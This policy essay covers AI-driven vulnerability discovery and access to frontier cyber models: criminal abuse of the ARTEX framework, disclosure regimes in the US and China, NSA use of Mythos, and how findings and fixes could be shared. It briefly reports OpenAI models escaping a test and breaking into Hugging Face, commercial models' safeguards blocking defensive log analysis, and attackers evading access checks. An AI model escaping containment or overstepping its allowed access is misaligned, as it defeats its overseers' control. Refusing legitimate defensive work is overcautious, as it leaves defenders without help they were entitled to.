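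At least one criminal could already find new flaws with AI while most of the world's defenders were waiting for access to Mythos Preview. In May 2026, about a month after Glasswing launched, Google's threat researchers confirmed what The Next Web calls the first known case of an AI system finding a zero-day and turning it into an exploit that someone then used. The criminal had used a frontier model to get around a second login step.

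By autumn such attacks no longer needed much skill. ARTEX, a free program published in July for authorised security tests, uses AI models to carry out a break-in from plain-language instructions. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it around the world since August, and that some had taken control of a target less than three hours after choosing it (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). In South Korea, attackers used it to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

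ARTEX has no model of its own and works with American and Chinese ones. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that the FBI analysed, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, capable enough and apparently do not refuse the work. They are weaker than the best open-weight models, which are themselves weaker than Mythos Preview. Criminals seem to have chosen them for price and convenience. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services, where a weaker model may be enough.

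IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that the 2,250 organisations counted as affected by one campaign had faced attempted logins, not confirmed breaches. It also reports that Amazon watched ARTEX agents search for stolen passwords to commercial AI services, which the attackers then used to pay for further searches. Closing off open-weight models would not have stopped this use of commercial services.

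### Denied the frontier while attackers use it

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a state whose adversaries attack with frontier models while its own defenders can't get anything equivalent because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision. The state's disadvantage depends on what the attackers have that it cannot get.

If the attackers use Kimi K3 or a DeepSeek model, a state that can pay for the computing power can use the same model and is no worse equipped than they are, although it has to find and repair its flaws while they need only one that works. The state is worse equipped if the attackers use a closed model through a stolen account or belong to the intelligence service of a producer state.

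In a hypothetical example, a ministry's software contains 200 flaws, and an attacker's frontier model would find 80 of them. The ministry searches the same code with a weaker open-weight model, finds 50 flaws and repairs them all. If the attacker's model would also have found all 50, 30 of its 80 remain. If the two models find flaws independently, the repairs remove only a quarter of the 80, leaving 60. A weaker model is therefore still useful, but how useful depends on how many of the same flaws the two models find, which the benchmarks do not measure.

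Woodward and Rogoyski limit the argument by noting that attackers in the campaigns they reviewed got in through familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI did not yet create a way in where basic security was sound. The Zero Energy result has since weakened that second point, because the models found a route that nobody had planted in a network built to be secure. Haigh cautioned that the test did not show that a model could get past a capable security team. For a ministry with neither patched systems nor such a team, the familiar weaknesses remain the more urgent problem.

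### A leveller for defenders or a gift to attackers

The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, has argued for basing national cyber defence on open-weight models. Siddharth Yadav of its Middle East branch rests the argument on the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The attack left more than 17,000 log entries. When Hugging Face tried to analyse them with leading commercial models, including Fable 5, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack code. The company then analysed them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so stolen passwords and other secrets never left its systems.

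Yadav argues that nobody can predict who will be attacked next, so no list of approved users will include all the right defenders. He concludes that most states should build on open models because they have no better option. That conclusion has become less convincing since October, when Anthropic began taking applications from any government security team. His point about approved lists still holds, because a hospital under attack cannot wait two days for an answer. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice, while a hospital in Nairobi, one of Yadav's examples, might have neither.

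Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated the cost of one long run on its simulated network at $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The difference matters to a ministry that wants to search all its code every month and to a criminal who wants to attack a thousand small firms.

The case against open weights is that nobody can withdraw a published model after discovering that it is more dangerous than expected. Z.ai took some account of this with GLM-5.3 by giving selected security partners access first and holding back the weights for two weeks. That is a short head start for system owners who take two months to install a fix. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned after the model's announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports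 his comment, suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, given how Kimi K3 had performed.

Attackers can get around access restrictions by lying about who they are, stealing an account or paying someone who has one, whereas a ministry that respects the developer's terms cannot. Publishing a model's weights therefore adds more to what the ministry can do than to what a capable spy can do. It may help unskilled criminals most, since identity checks and safeguards would otherwise have stopped them. Whether a particular state gains on balance depends on its ability to repair flaws and install the fixes. A state that searches its own code and fixes what it finds gets a real substitute for some of what it was denied, while one that leaves known flaws open for months mainly faces more attackers.

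### The American dispute over open models

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so American policy on such models largely concerns Chinese ones. ORF Middle East reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied American regulators to restrict open models, citing cyber and biological attacks. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers.

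Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to free models, while Nvidia sells the chips and Google and Microsoft rent out the data centres that run them. Either argument may still be right, but these interests are a reason to give the government tests more weight than the letter or the lobbying.

The dispute also came to include the copying of American models. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), an unsigned repost and a weak source, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July after saying the government was finding traces of American models in many Chinese ones. It adds that he blamed a Chinese model for an Iranian cyberattack in November without offering evidence.

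An American restriction on Chinese open-weight models would affect dependent states even though Washington cannot recall copies already downloaded. Many governments and firms rent their computing power from American cloud companies, which would have to stop running the banned models. A ministry that had switched to Kimi K3 after the June export order could then lose it, much as ENISA lost Mythos, unless it had its own machines. Criminals with a downloaded copy would keep using it. A ban could slow them later if losing American customers persuaded Chinese developers to publish fewer strong models, but excluded defenders would lose those models too. Beijing could also restrict future models, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, for example after attackers had used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

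## When the state that controls access also wants flaws for attack

The United States and China both have intelligence services that break into foreign computers, and those services can use a flaw only until their targets fix it. A government that finds a flaw in Windows can report it to Microsoft, which protects every user, or keep it secret and use it to read a rival's files. It cannot do both for long, because the rival installs the same updates as everyone else. A state with the best search tools finds more flaws, so it faces this choice more often.

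A state that controls the strongest models can defend itself better, because it can search its own code for flaws early, and attack better, because its spies can search other people's code. Its officials may also learn which flaws in common products are still unpatched, without deciding to withhold any flaw from vendors. For example, a government that saw Anthropic's unpublished reports could use them for months without delaying the vendors' fixes.

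### How the United States decides

American agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. *On VEP* recounts that the White House first acknowledged the process in a 2014 blog post after the Heartbleed flaw, and that a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, revealed more. In the post, Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, listed questions that officials consider, including whether the government could use a flaw for a short time before disclosing it.

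The White House published the current charter in November 2017. *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson, 2017) welcomed it as a long-needed step away from secrecy. Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw submits it to the NSA, which acts as secretariat, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to object. Disputes go to a board that includes the NSA, the CIA and the FBI as well as civilian departments such as Treasury, Commerce and Energy. Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

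The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm it could do. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations, and also considers American companies' interests and foreign relations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to keep a flaw secret, but its priorities are largely American. Officials count a foreign hospital when they assess how widely people use a product. When they consider foreign relations, however, they assess the damage to the United States if others learned that it had known about the flaw.

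An agency can use a flaw that the board never considers. The charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners and flaws tied to sensitive operations, and the government keeps the details of these exemptions secret. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to open a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the technical details.

The government publishes little about the results. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows 10. Attackers could have used the flaw to read encrypted web traffic and pass off malicious programs as Microsoft's own (Loomis and Scott, 2021, *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*). The first official yearly count, reported by the journalist Kim Zetter in 2025, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. It did not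 include the number withheld, so outsiders cannot work out what share the government disclosed.

*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) concluded that the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. Reformers want private-sector members, shorter retention of flaws and more frequent reviews, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Because the process rests on executive policy, a president can change it without Congress. *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* notes that the charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge, and that the administration abolished that post in 2018.

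*After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that AI is now finding so many flaws that the process must change. Recent figures support this. In April 2026 alone, Mythos Preview found 231 critical or important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to internal records described in ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. That is about six times the number the whole government disclosed in fiscal 2023. If the NSA found flaws at that rate, the board could not debate each one. It would need a general rule, and whether that rule favoured disclosing flaws or keeping them would matter more than any single vote.

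### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The ministry passes the reports to the police and the national computer emergency team. The rules also bar people from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's vendor. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can therefore tell Microsoft about it, but not an American security company that could warn Microsoft's customers.

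Vendors rarely write a fix in two days, so the state usually learns of a flaw while every user is still exposed. In 2021, Alibaba's cloud division reported the Log4j flaw to Apache without promptly telling the ministry, which responded by suspending a partnership with the division for six months.

The evidence that these reports reach Chinese intelligence is substantial but indirect. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso examined where the reports go in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found that the emergency team shares flaws with partners, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This shows that the service has access to the flaws, but not what it does with them. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, and that the increase probably reflected the first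 full year of the rules. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with others.

Older evidence comes closer to showing that intelligence officers interfered. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security was unusually slow to publish flaws that Chinese hackers were using. The database's operators later backdated at least 267 entries, which hid the delays. But that was a different database, and the delays predated the two-day rule. None of these findings traces a particular flaw from a vendor's compulsory report to an attack.

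Mosk found that the share of flaws in Chinese products published by independent issuers outside China did not change after Glasswing. That share would probably have risen if China had begun holding back more flaws. His data cannot rule out that an intelligence service used some of those flaws in the weeks before they were published.

American vendors have no general duty to report every flaw they find to the government. But if companies report unfixed flaws to the June order's clearinghouse, part of a programme called Gold Eagle, officials could get a similar early view of them. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

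### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

In April 2026 Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview and that its British counterparts said they had access through AISI. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also had the model, while CISA was still waiting for it. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly that the agency wanted access to a wide range of models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

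The claim that Anthropic placed engineers at the NSA comes from a Financial Times report in early June, which TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarizes. According to the report, about six engineers were guiding the agency's use of Mythos and adapting the model for particular tasks. A person close to the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the agency was using the model in live operations or whether the engineers were helping with any. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

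Many outlets repeated the story, but that doesn't corroborate it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* has a more definite headline but relies on the same Financial Times report. The Next Web attributes a matching account to TechTimes.

In August, the New York Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. Current and former officials described tests of whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks, according to Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar*, a Spanish-language version of the report. One recently departed official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

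Together, the two reports make it credible that the NSA has used Mythos offensively, at least in tests. Neither identifies a foreign network that the agency entered with Mythos or a flaw that it found with the model and kept secret. It is reasonable to infer from the agency's job and the existence of the VEP that it keeps some flaws secret, but the public evidence does not connect any of them to Mythos.

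In May, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a classified contract then close to completion would bar the NSA from using the model on Americans' data, but they mentioned no such protection for foreigners. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits.

The NSA, which wants the strongest hacking tools, also influences what outsiders learn about new models. Under the June order, its director decides when to share the results of the government's classified tests, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. The letter also cites reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. CAISI did publish assessments of two Chinese models in July, so any such order did not stop all publication.

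### Whether dependent states can trust what they receive

A dependent state that receives a list of flaws from a producer state can check that each flaw is real, but not that the list is complete. The producer could report forty flaws and withhold the two that its spies find most useful. The dependent state would then be safer from everyone except the producer, which it might now trust more.

Governments have been deceived in a similar way. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. The agencies rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. The machines still protected messages from most other eavesdroppers.

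Access to a model is harder to tamper with than a list of flaws, because a ministry that runs its own search sees all the results. To mislead the ministry, the developer would have to make the model overlook certain flaws, and there is no public evidence that any developer has done so. The more realistic danger is that the developer also holds the results, and its government may demand them. Secrecy about who gets access adds to suspicion. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of an American think tank, published an essay arguing that when companies choose recipients in private, excluded organisations can only guess whether the choice was based on risk, relevance or relationships.

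There are good reasons to be less distrustful. Most of the flaws that Mythos finds in major products go to vendors, who want them fixed. At a meeting in May, Microsoft managers urged engineers to fix as much as possible before the end of the month, when they expected the rest of the world to catch up. An intelligence agency cannot easily stop thousands of such fixes. This is less reassuring for Chinese products, because their vendors must report flaws to the Chinese government at once.

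The producer state also runs the same software. Mythos found flaws in classified American systems during a government test, an official said (Constantin, 2026). Keeping flaws secret has hurt Americans before. The NSA reportedly used the EternalBlue exploit for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that it had been stolen. NotPetya later used the exploit against American companies.

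But a state can protect its most important machines without telling the vendor, for example by blocking the traffic that triggers a flaw. And it has no defensive reason to report a flaw in software that it doesn't use. If the NSA found a way into a Kenyan tax system that runs nowhere else, keeping it secret would put no American computer at risk. Dependent states therefore have the least reason to trust a producer state about their national code, where they also most need outside help.

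### How often two parties find the same flaw

A flaw kept secret for attack stays useful only until somebody else finds it. American officials have long defended keeping flaws that "nobody but us" could find or exploit, and two studies from 2017 measured how often others find the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, used 207 exploits from a private stockpile to estimate that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and found that people independently discovered 15 to 20% of them at least twice within a year.

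If the yearly chance of rediscovery is a constant *r*, the chance that a flaw is still secret after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)^*t*

Half of a stockpile would still be secret after about 12 years at a rate of 5.7% a year, after about three years at 20%, and after one year at 50%. The two studies differ partly because a stockpile contains flaws that other people have already missed, whereas many researchers search popular browsers for bounties. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and didn't report it, so the true rates may be higher.

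AI seems to have increased how often researchers independently find the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online store in April and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed with Linux distributions to keep a flaw secret for five days, but within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. These are striking cases that someone chose to write about, so they don't show how often this happens in general.

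In *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (Federal News Network, 2026), a security company claims to have reproduced Mythos findings in FreeBSD and the video program FFmpeg, and to have found 12 more flaws in the same code. Anthropic had already published the Mythos findings, so reproducing them was easier than discovering them. If the 12 additional flaws were in code that Mythos had searched thoroughly, they suggest that even a strong model misses flaws that others can find.

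The rediscovery rate is higher when different models tend to find the same easy flaws. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and two states' models each find 100. If each model finds a random 100 of the 1,000, about 10 flaws will be found by both. If each instead finds a random 100 of the same 200 easy flaws, the overlap is about 50. The Decoder's cases look more like the second situation, at least for flaws that public models can find. A state with exclusive access to a stronger model can still expect some of the harder flaws it finds to stay secret until rivals catch up.

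AI may therefore shorten the time that states keep flaws secret more than it reduces the number they keep. An agency that expects a rival to find a flaw within months has reason to use it quickly. Attackers exploited about 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025, according to Google figures reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). These figures include attacks by criminals and count only detected attacks, but they show no decline in the use of secret flaws.

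Easier searching could also favour disclosure, because an agency that can replace a flaw within a week loses less by reporting it. But reporting it also does less to weaken a rival that can find replacements too. In 2014 the security expert Dan Geer argued that if flaws were scarce, the United States should buy them up and publish them to use up everyone's supply, but that this would be pointless if they were plentiful. The thousands of findings in 2026 suggest that flaws are still plentiful, although repeated searches of the same code may eventually make them scarce.

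Attackers also increasingly exploit flaws that are already public. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Roughly 31 of the 2025 flaws and 53 of the 2026 flaws were not zero-days, so the number of already published flaws that attackers began exploiting rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6. An AI agent had discovered one flaw that attackers exploited within four days of its publication. A foreign intelligence service often has no need to keep a flaw secret when its target is a ministry that takes two months to install a fix.

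## What those who hold the models could share

A producer state may want some software flaws abroad to stay unpatched, but those flaws can also expose its own companies' foreign suppliers, customers and branches. The state and its AI developers could help other countries by sharing models, findings, fixes or the means to install those fixes.

### Models

A government security team can already apply to Anthropic for basic access to Mythos. For more sensitive work, a developer could let foreign agencies use a model somewhere it controls, such as a guarded office or a sealed-off part of a cloud service. American agencies already have the cloud option. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that vetted public-sector teams can now use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud built for US government work.

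Anthropic, the cloud company and probably the US government would have to agree to a foreign version. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to a White House request not to distribute Mythos more widely, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026).

Temporary access could be enough for a first search. The American contractor Booz Allen told Anthropic's programme that one analyst with Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in twelve days. It said such a review used to take a larger team several months. At that pace, one analyst would need 60 days for 40 systems. Booz Allen sells this kind of work, and the twelve days do not include time to repair what the analyst found.

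The computing cost is modest. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in April, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. If other searches use as many tokens, 40 of them would cost roughly $256,000. The ministry would also have to pay programmers to check and repair the flaws.

If a ministry uses a model directly, the developer sees the ministry's code, and the ministry could use the model to attack other people's systems. The scanning service that Anthropic opened in August reduces the danger of misuse but does not hide the code from Anthropic. States that have a lot of national software, and programmers who can repair it, would gain the most from access to a model.

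### Guarantees, and who can break them

After the June export order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report his warning, want dependent states to negotiate assurances like those that countries seek for energy and arms supplies. The assurances would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks its word. They also recommend contracts with notice and transition periods. With 30 days' notice, a ministry that needs 60 days to move to another model would go without one for 30 days instead of 60.

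Those who hold the models could easily publish their criteria for access. An essay from Aspen Digital proposes a public framework that specifies who is eligible, what participants must do, who gets access when, who coordinates and who makes the rules. A ministry that was refused access could then see which condition it had failed to meet. The essay's four authors work for Comcast, an American telecoms company that might qualify for access, and they write mainly about American infrastructure.

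A company can make credible promises about its own decisions, such as how long it will keep an old model running or how much notice it will give before closing an account, but it cannot promise to disobey its government. When Anthropic's customers lost access to its models in June, they had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Those who used the models through a cloud company lost access too. Compensation would not have given them a working model.

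A promise from the US government would be worth more, but a later administration could drop it, as the Trump administration dropped the 2025 chip framework. The promise would be more credible if breaking it were expensive, for example because foreign customers brought in much of the developers' revenue. In a modest version, the government would name in advance the foreign defenders who would keep access when it restricts a model for others. Under such an arrangement, ENISA might have kept its access to Mythos in June.

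### Findings

Advance warning of a flaw helps a national response team, the office that coordinates a country's defence against cyberattacks, as long as the team has some authority over ministries' networks.

The finder and the vendor would normally have to agree to such a warning. Glasswing members' agreements initially included confidentiality clauses, which the members had requested because they feared that attackers would target them. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reports that Anthropic relaxed the clauses in May. Members could then share findings with regulators, government agencies and other companies, subject to the usual rules of responsible disclosure. The change allowed them to warn a foreign government but did not require them to.

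Even the government of a producer state can miss out on early warning. In 2017 researchers told Intel about Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in the processors of most computers. Intel warned some large customers, reportedly including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. The companies involved planned to publish the flaws in January 2018, but had to do so six days early because outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux code.

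Sharing more widely can lead to leaks, as Microsoft has found. Through one programme, the company gives selected security firms details of flaws shortly before releasing fixes, so that their products can block attacks. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese firewall maker from the programme over a leak. In 2025, after attacks on SharePoint, it stopped sending example attack code to some companies in China while it investigated whether information from the programme had leaked again.

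Each additional recipient increases the risk, and so does each additional day of secrecy. Suppose that every recipient has the same small chance *q* of leaking a flaw on any given day, independently of the others. With *n* recipients and *T* days until the fix, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n* × *T*)

If each recipient has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a flaw on any given day (*q*), ten recipients who know about it for 90 days have an 8.6% chance of at least one leak. With 190 national teams, the chance rises to 82%, but it falls to 5.5% if those teams learn of the flaw only three days before the fix. The value of *q* is invented, and some teams are far more likely to leak than others, but the formula suggests telling a few defenders early and the rest shortly before publication.

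A warning can also leave out the details. In October 2022 the OpenSSL project announced that it would release a critical fix a week later, but did not describe the flaw. Administrators could find out where they ran OpenSSL and schedule staff, while attackers learned almost nothing. Any state could use such a notice, including one that nobody would trust with the details of an unfixed flaw.

Trust is a particular problem when response teams have close ties to intelligence agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and China's response team shares flaws with the Ministry of State Security. Anyone who reports a flaw to either team may also be revealing it to people who break into foreign networks. The cryptographic fingerprints on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard do not show whom the company has told about each flaw.

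Briefings avoid some of this risk because they can describe what a model does without identifying particular flaws. In April, members of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, began sharing what they knew about Mythos. Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos* mentions concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model.

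The following month, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the board's members on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defences. The Irish Times lists China as a member, so detailed reports on unfixed flaws would have reached Chinese officials, even though Anthropic bars Chinese companies from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* notes that the briefing would not settle who gets access, and that its date was not public.

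Even a general briefing could reach many governments that have no direct contact with an AI developer. The Financial Stability Board (2026) has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions and regular contact with about 70 others. By August its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, was urging financial firms to prepare to restore critical systems from "bare metal", or machines with nothing on them. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, adds that the board was studying how these firms could safely use frontier models for defence.

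### Fixes

Fixes for open-source software already reach every state, but someone has to pay to find and fix the flaws. Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, supports patching in widely used projects, automated scanning and designs that stop whole classes of attack. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, which volunteers cannot spend on living expenses. Anthropic had earlier given $4 million in cash. In March seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million for security work, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

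Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said in the foundation's announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for open-source security teams. He wanted people to help with the reports. Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 38,000 findings by early November. As a rough estimate, if each took one day to check and repair, the work would take one person about 173 years at 220 working days a year. At $100,000 a year, that would cost about $17 million, more than the entire March grant.

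Anthropic's free scanning service saves some time but leaves maintainers to check the findings. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that the service sends findings that no human has reviewed, but only to projects that opt in. A well-staffed project can start repairs sooner this way, but a lone volunteer may do better to decline.

Donors could direct some of this work towards software that poorer states rely on. DHIS2, an open-source system developed at the University of Oslo, helps health ministries in dozens of low- and middle-income countries collect and analyse data. MOSIP, which began in India, is an open-source platform for national identity systems. A fix to either could protect many ministries, and the project's maintainers could accept it without asking any government. Ministries that have modified the software would still have to adapt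 the fix to their own versions.

Fixes can also arrive faster than anyone can safely install them. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026) relays a report that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had temporarily overwhelmed systems in American finance and at the NSA. The report cited anonymous sources, but the US director of national intelligence had also linked an NSA outage to patching PHP. If the NSA struggles with a rush of updates, a ministry with three security staff is unlikely to manage better.

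### Help with installing

Any government, development bank or company that the receiving state trusts can help with installation, without needing an AI developer's agreement. It can pay for staff, replace systems that no longer get updates or hire a provider to manage a ministry's computers. Replacing 2,000 computers at $600 each would cost $1.2 million, plus the cost of moving the old data and training the users.

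Aid on a useful scale has precedents. In 2023 the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million for cybersecurity, but this came about a year after the ransomware attacks. The amount promised to this one country is close to the size of Anthropic's credit fund for open-source software worldwide.

Managed services appeal to small states because they need fewer local specialists, but they also give outsiders extensive access to a state's networks. In 2021 criminals attacked software from the American company Kaseya that service providers used to manage their customers' computers, and used it to spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses. A donor whose contractor runs a ministry's network could also spy on the ministry, so a receiving state would want to choose the contractor itself and keep the power to dismiss it.

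The market serves these organisations poorly. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that security vendors have little reason to build products for a small, fragmented group of customers, and that training specialists takes years even when employers raise pay. They suggest that governments promise to buy tools that meet set standards, and that banks and pension funds help pay because widespread attacks would hurt their investments. They also mention a national service programme for engineers. All three ideas could work across borders, though taxpayers may object to paying for another country's engineers.

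Anthropic acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding flaws had become easier than ever. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a description of critical infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Help with installing fixes would most benefit states that already receive plenty of them but leave them unused.

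### The case against wider sharing

Opponents of wider sharing argue that every new user might misuse a model or let someone steal access to it, and that attackers would catch up sooner. They add that computing power is scarce, so a developer should reserve it for the defenders who protect the most people.

Misuse is a serious concern when the user is a government. Several governments have used commercial spyware against journalists and opposition politicians, and the agencies responsible could probably have passed an identity check. A developer can watch for attacks while someone uses its model, but it cannot see how an agency later uses a flaw found with the model. This is a good reason to limit many governments to scans of their own code, but not to withhold fixes or computers from them.

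Theft is a smaller danger if foreign agencies get accounts, which the developer can close, rather than copies of the weights. Approved users could still copy a model's skills by distillation, which Ee and Kraprayoon consider extremely hard to stop. But millions of people already use the developers' ordinary models, so a few hundred government accounts add little to that risk.

The head-start argument for restricting access weakens as a model ages. Even if open-weight models lag the frontier by eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, one as capable as Mythos Preview was expected by December 2026. After that, refusing an honest ministry access to Mythos Preview would do little to stop attackers. The argument still supports restricting newer models, so a developer could set a date for each model by which it would give access to any vetted government.

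Computing power is scarce in general, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, but searching national software would not take much of it. If 190 states each ran the 40 searches described above, it would cost about $49 million, or half the usage credits that Anthropic promised Glasswing members in April. Repeated searches would cost more, and the price may not reflect how hard it is to find spare chips. Still, lack of capacity looks like a reason to make states take turns rather than to exclude them.

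### The case for wider sharing

Supporters of sharing argue that weakly defended states endanger everyone. Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). The International Monetary Fund has warned that attackers may target regions with weaker defences. The best evidence is NotPetya, which entered multinational companies through their offices in Ukraine.

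But only some weak links matter to other countries. An attack on a bank that processes international payments can spread losses abroad, whereas an attack on a land registry mostly hurts the people whose land it records. Richer states therefore have a self-interested reason to help with banks, ports and telephone networks. The case for helping with a land registry rests more on fairness and on the harm to citizens of the country attacked.

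The other main argument is that exclusion pushes states towards rivals. American restrictions on GPS contributed to the building of three other satellite systems, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate cost tens of billions of dollars in total. For AI, the evidence so far shows states looking for alternatives more than moving towards rivals. European governments joined an American-led supply-chain agreement while the June restrictions were still in force.

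A country that controls access to advanced models can draw other states closer. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of a partnership with the United States. Chatham House expects some countries to offer data, energy or favourable treatment in exchange for advanced models, but warns that this would not guarantee access in a crisis. A producer state might therefore gain influence in the short term by excluding others, but would lose some of it if they found substitutes.

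Both arguments support sharing fixes and help installing them more strongly than they support sharing unrestricted use of the newest models. Patched systems make neighbouring networks safer and give attackers few new abilities. Letting more people direct Mythos 5.2 at any target creates new dangers, and most states could get much of the benefit from scans of their own code instead.

### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

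The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, combines access to a dangerous technology with limits on its use. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

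The treaty largely succeeded in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back. In return, members received help with medicine, farming and power stations, though only about 30 countries run nuclear power reactors.

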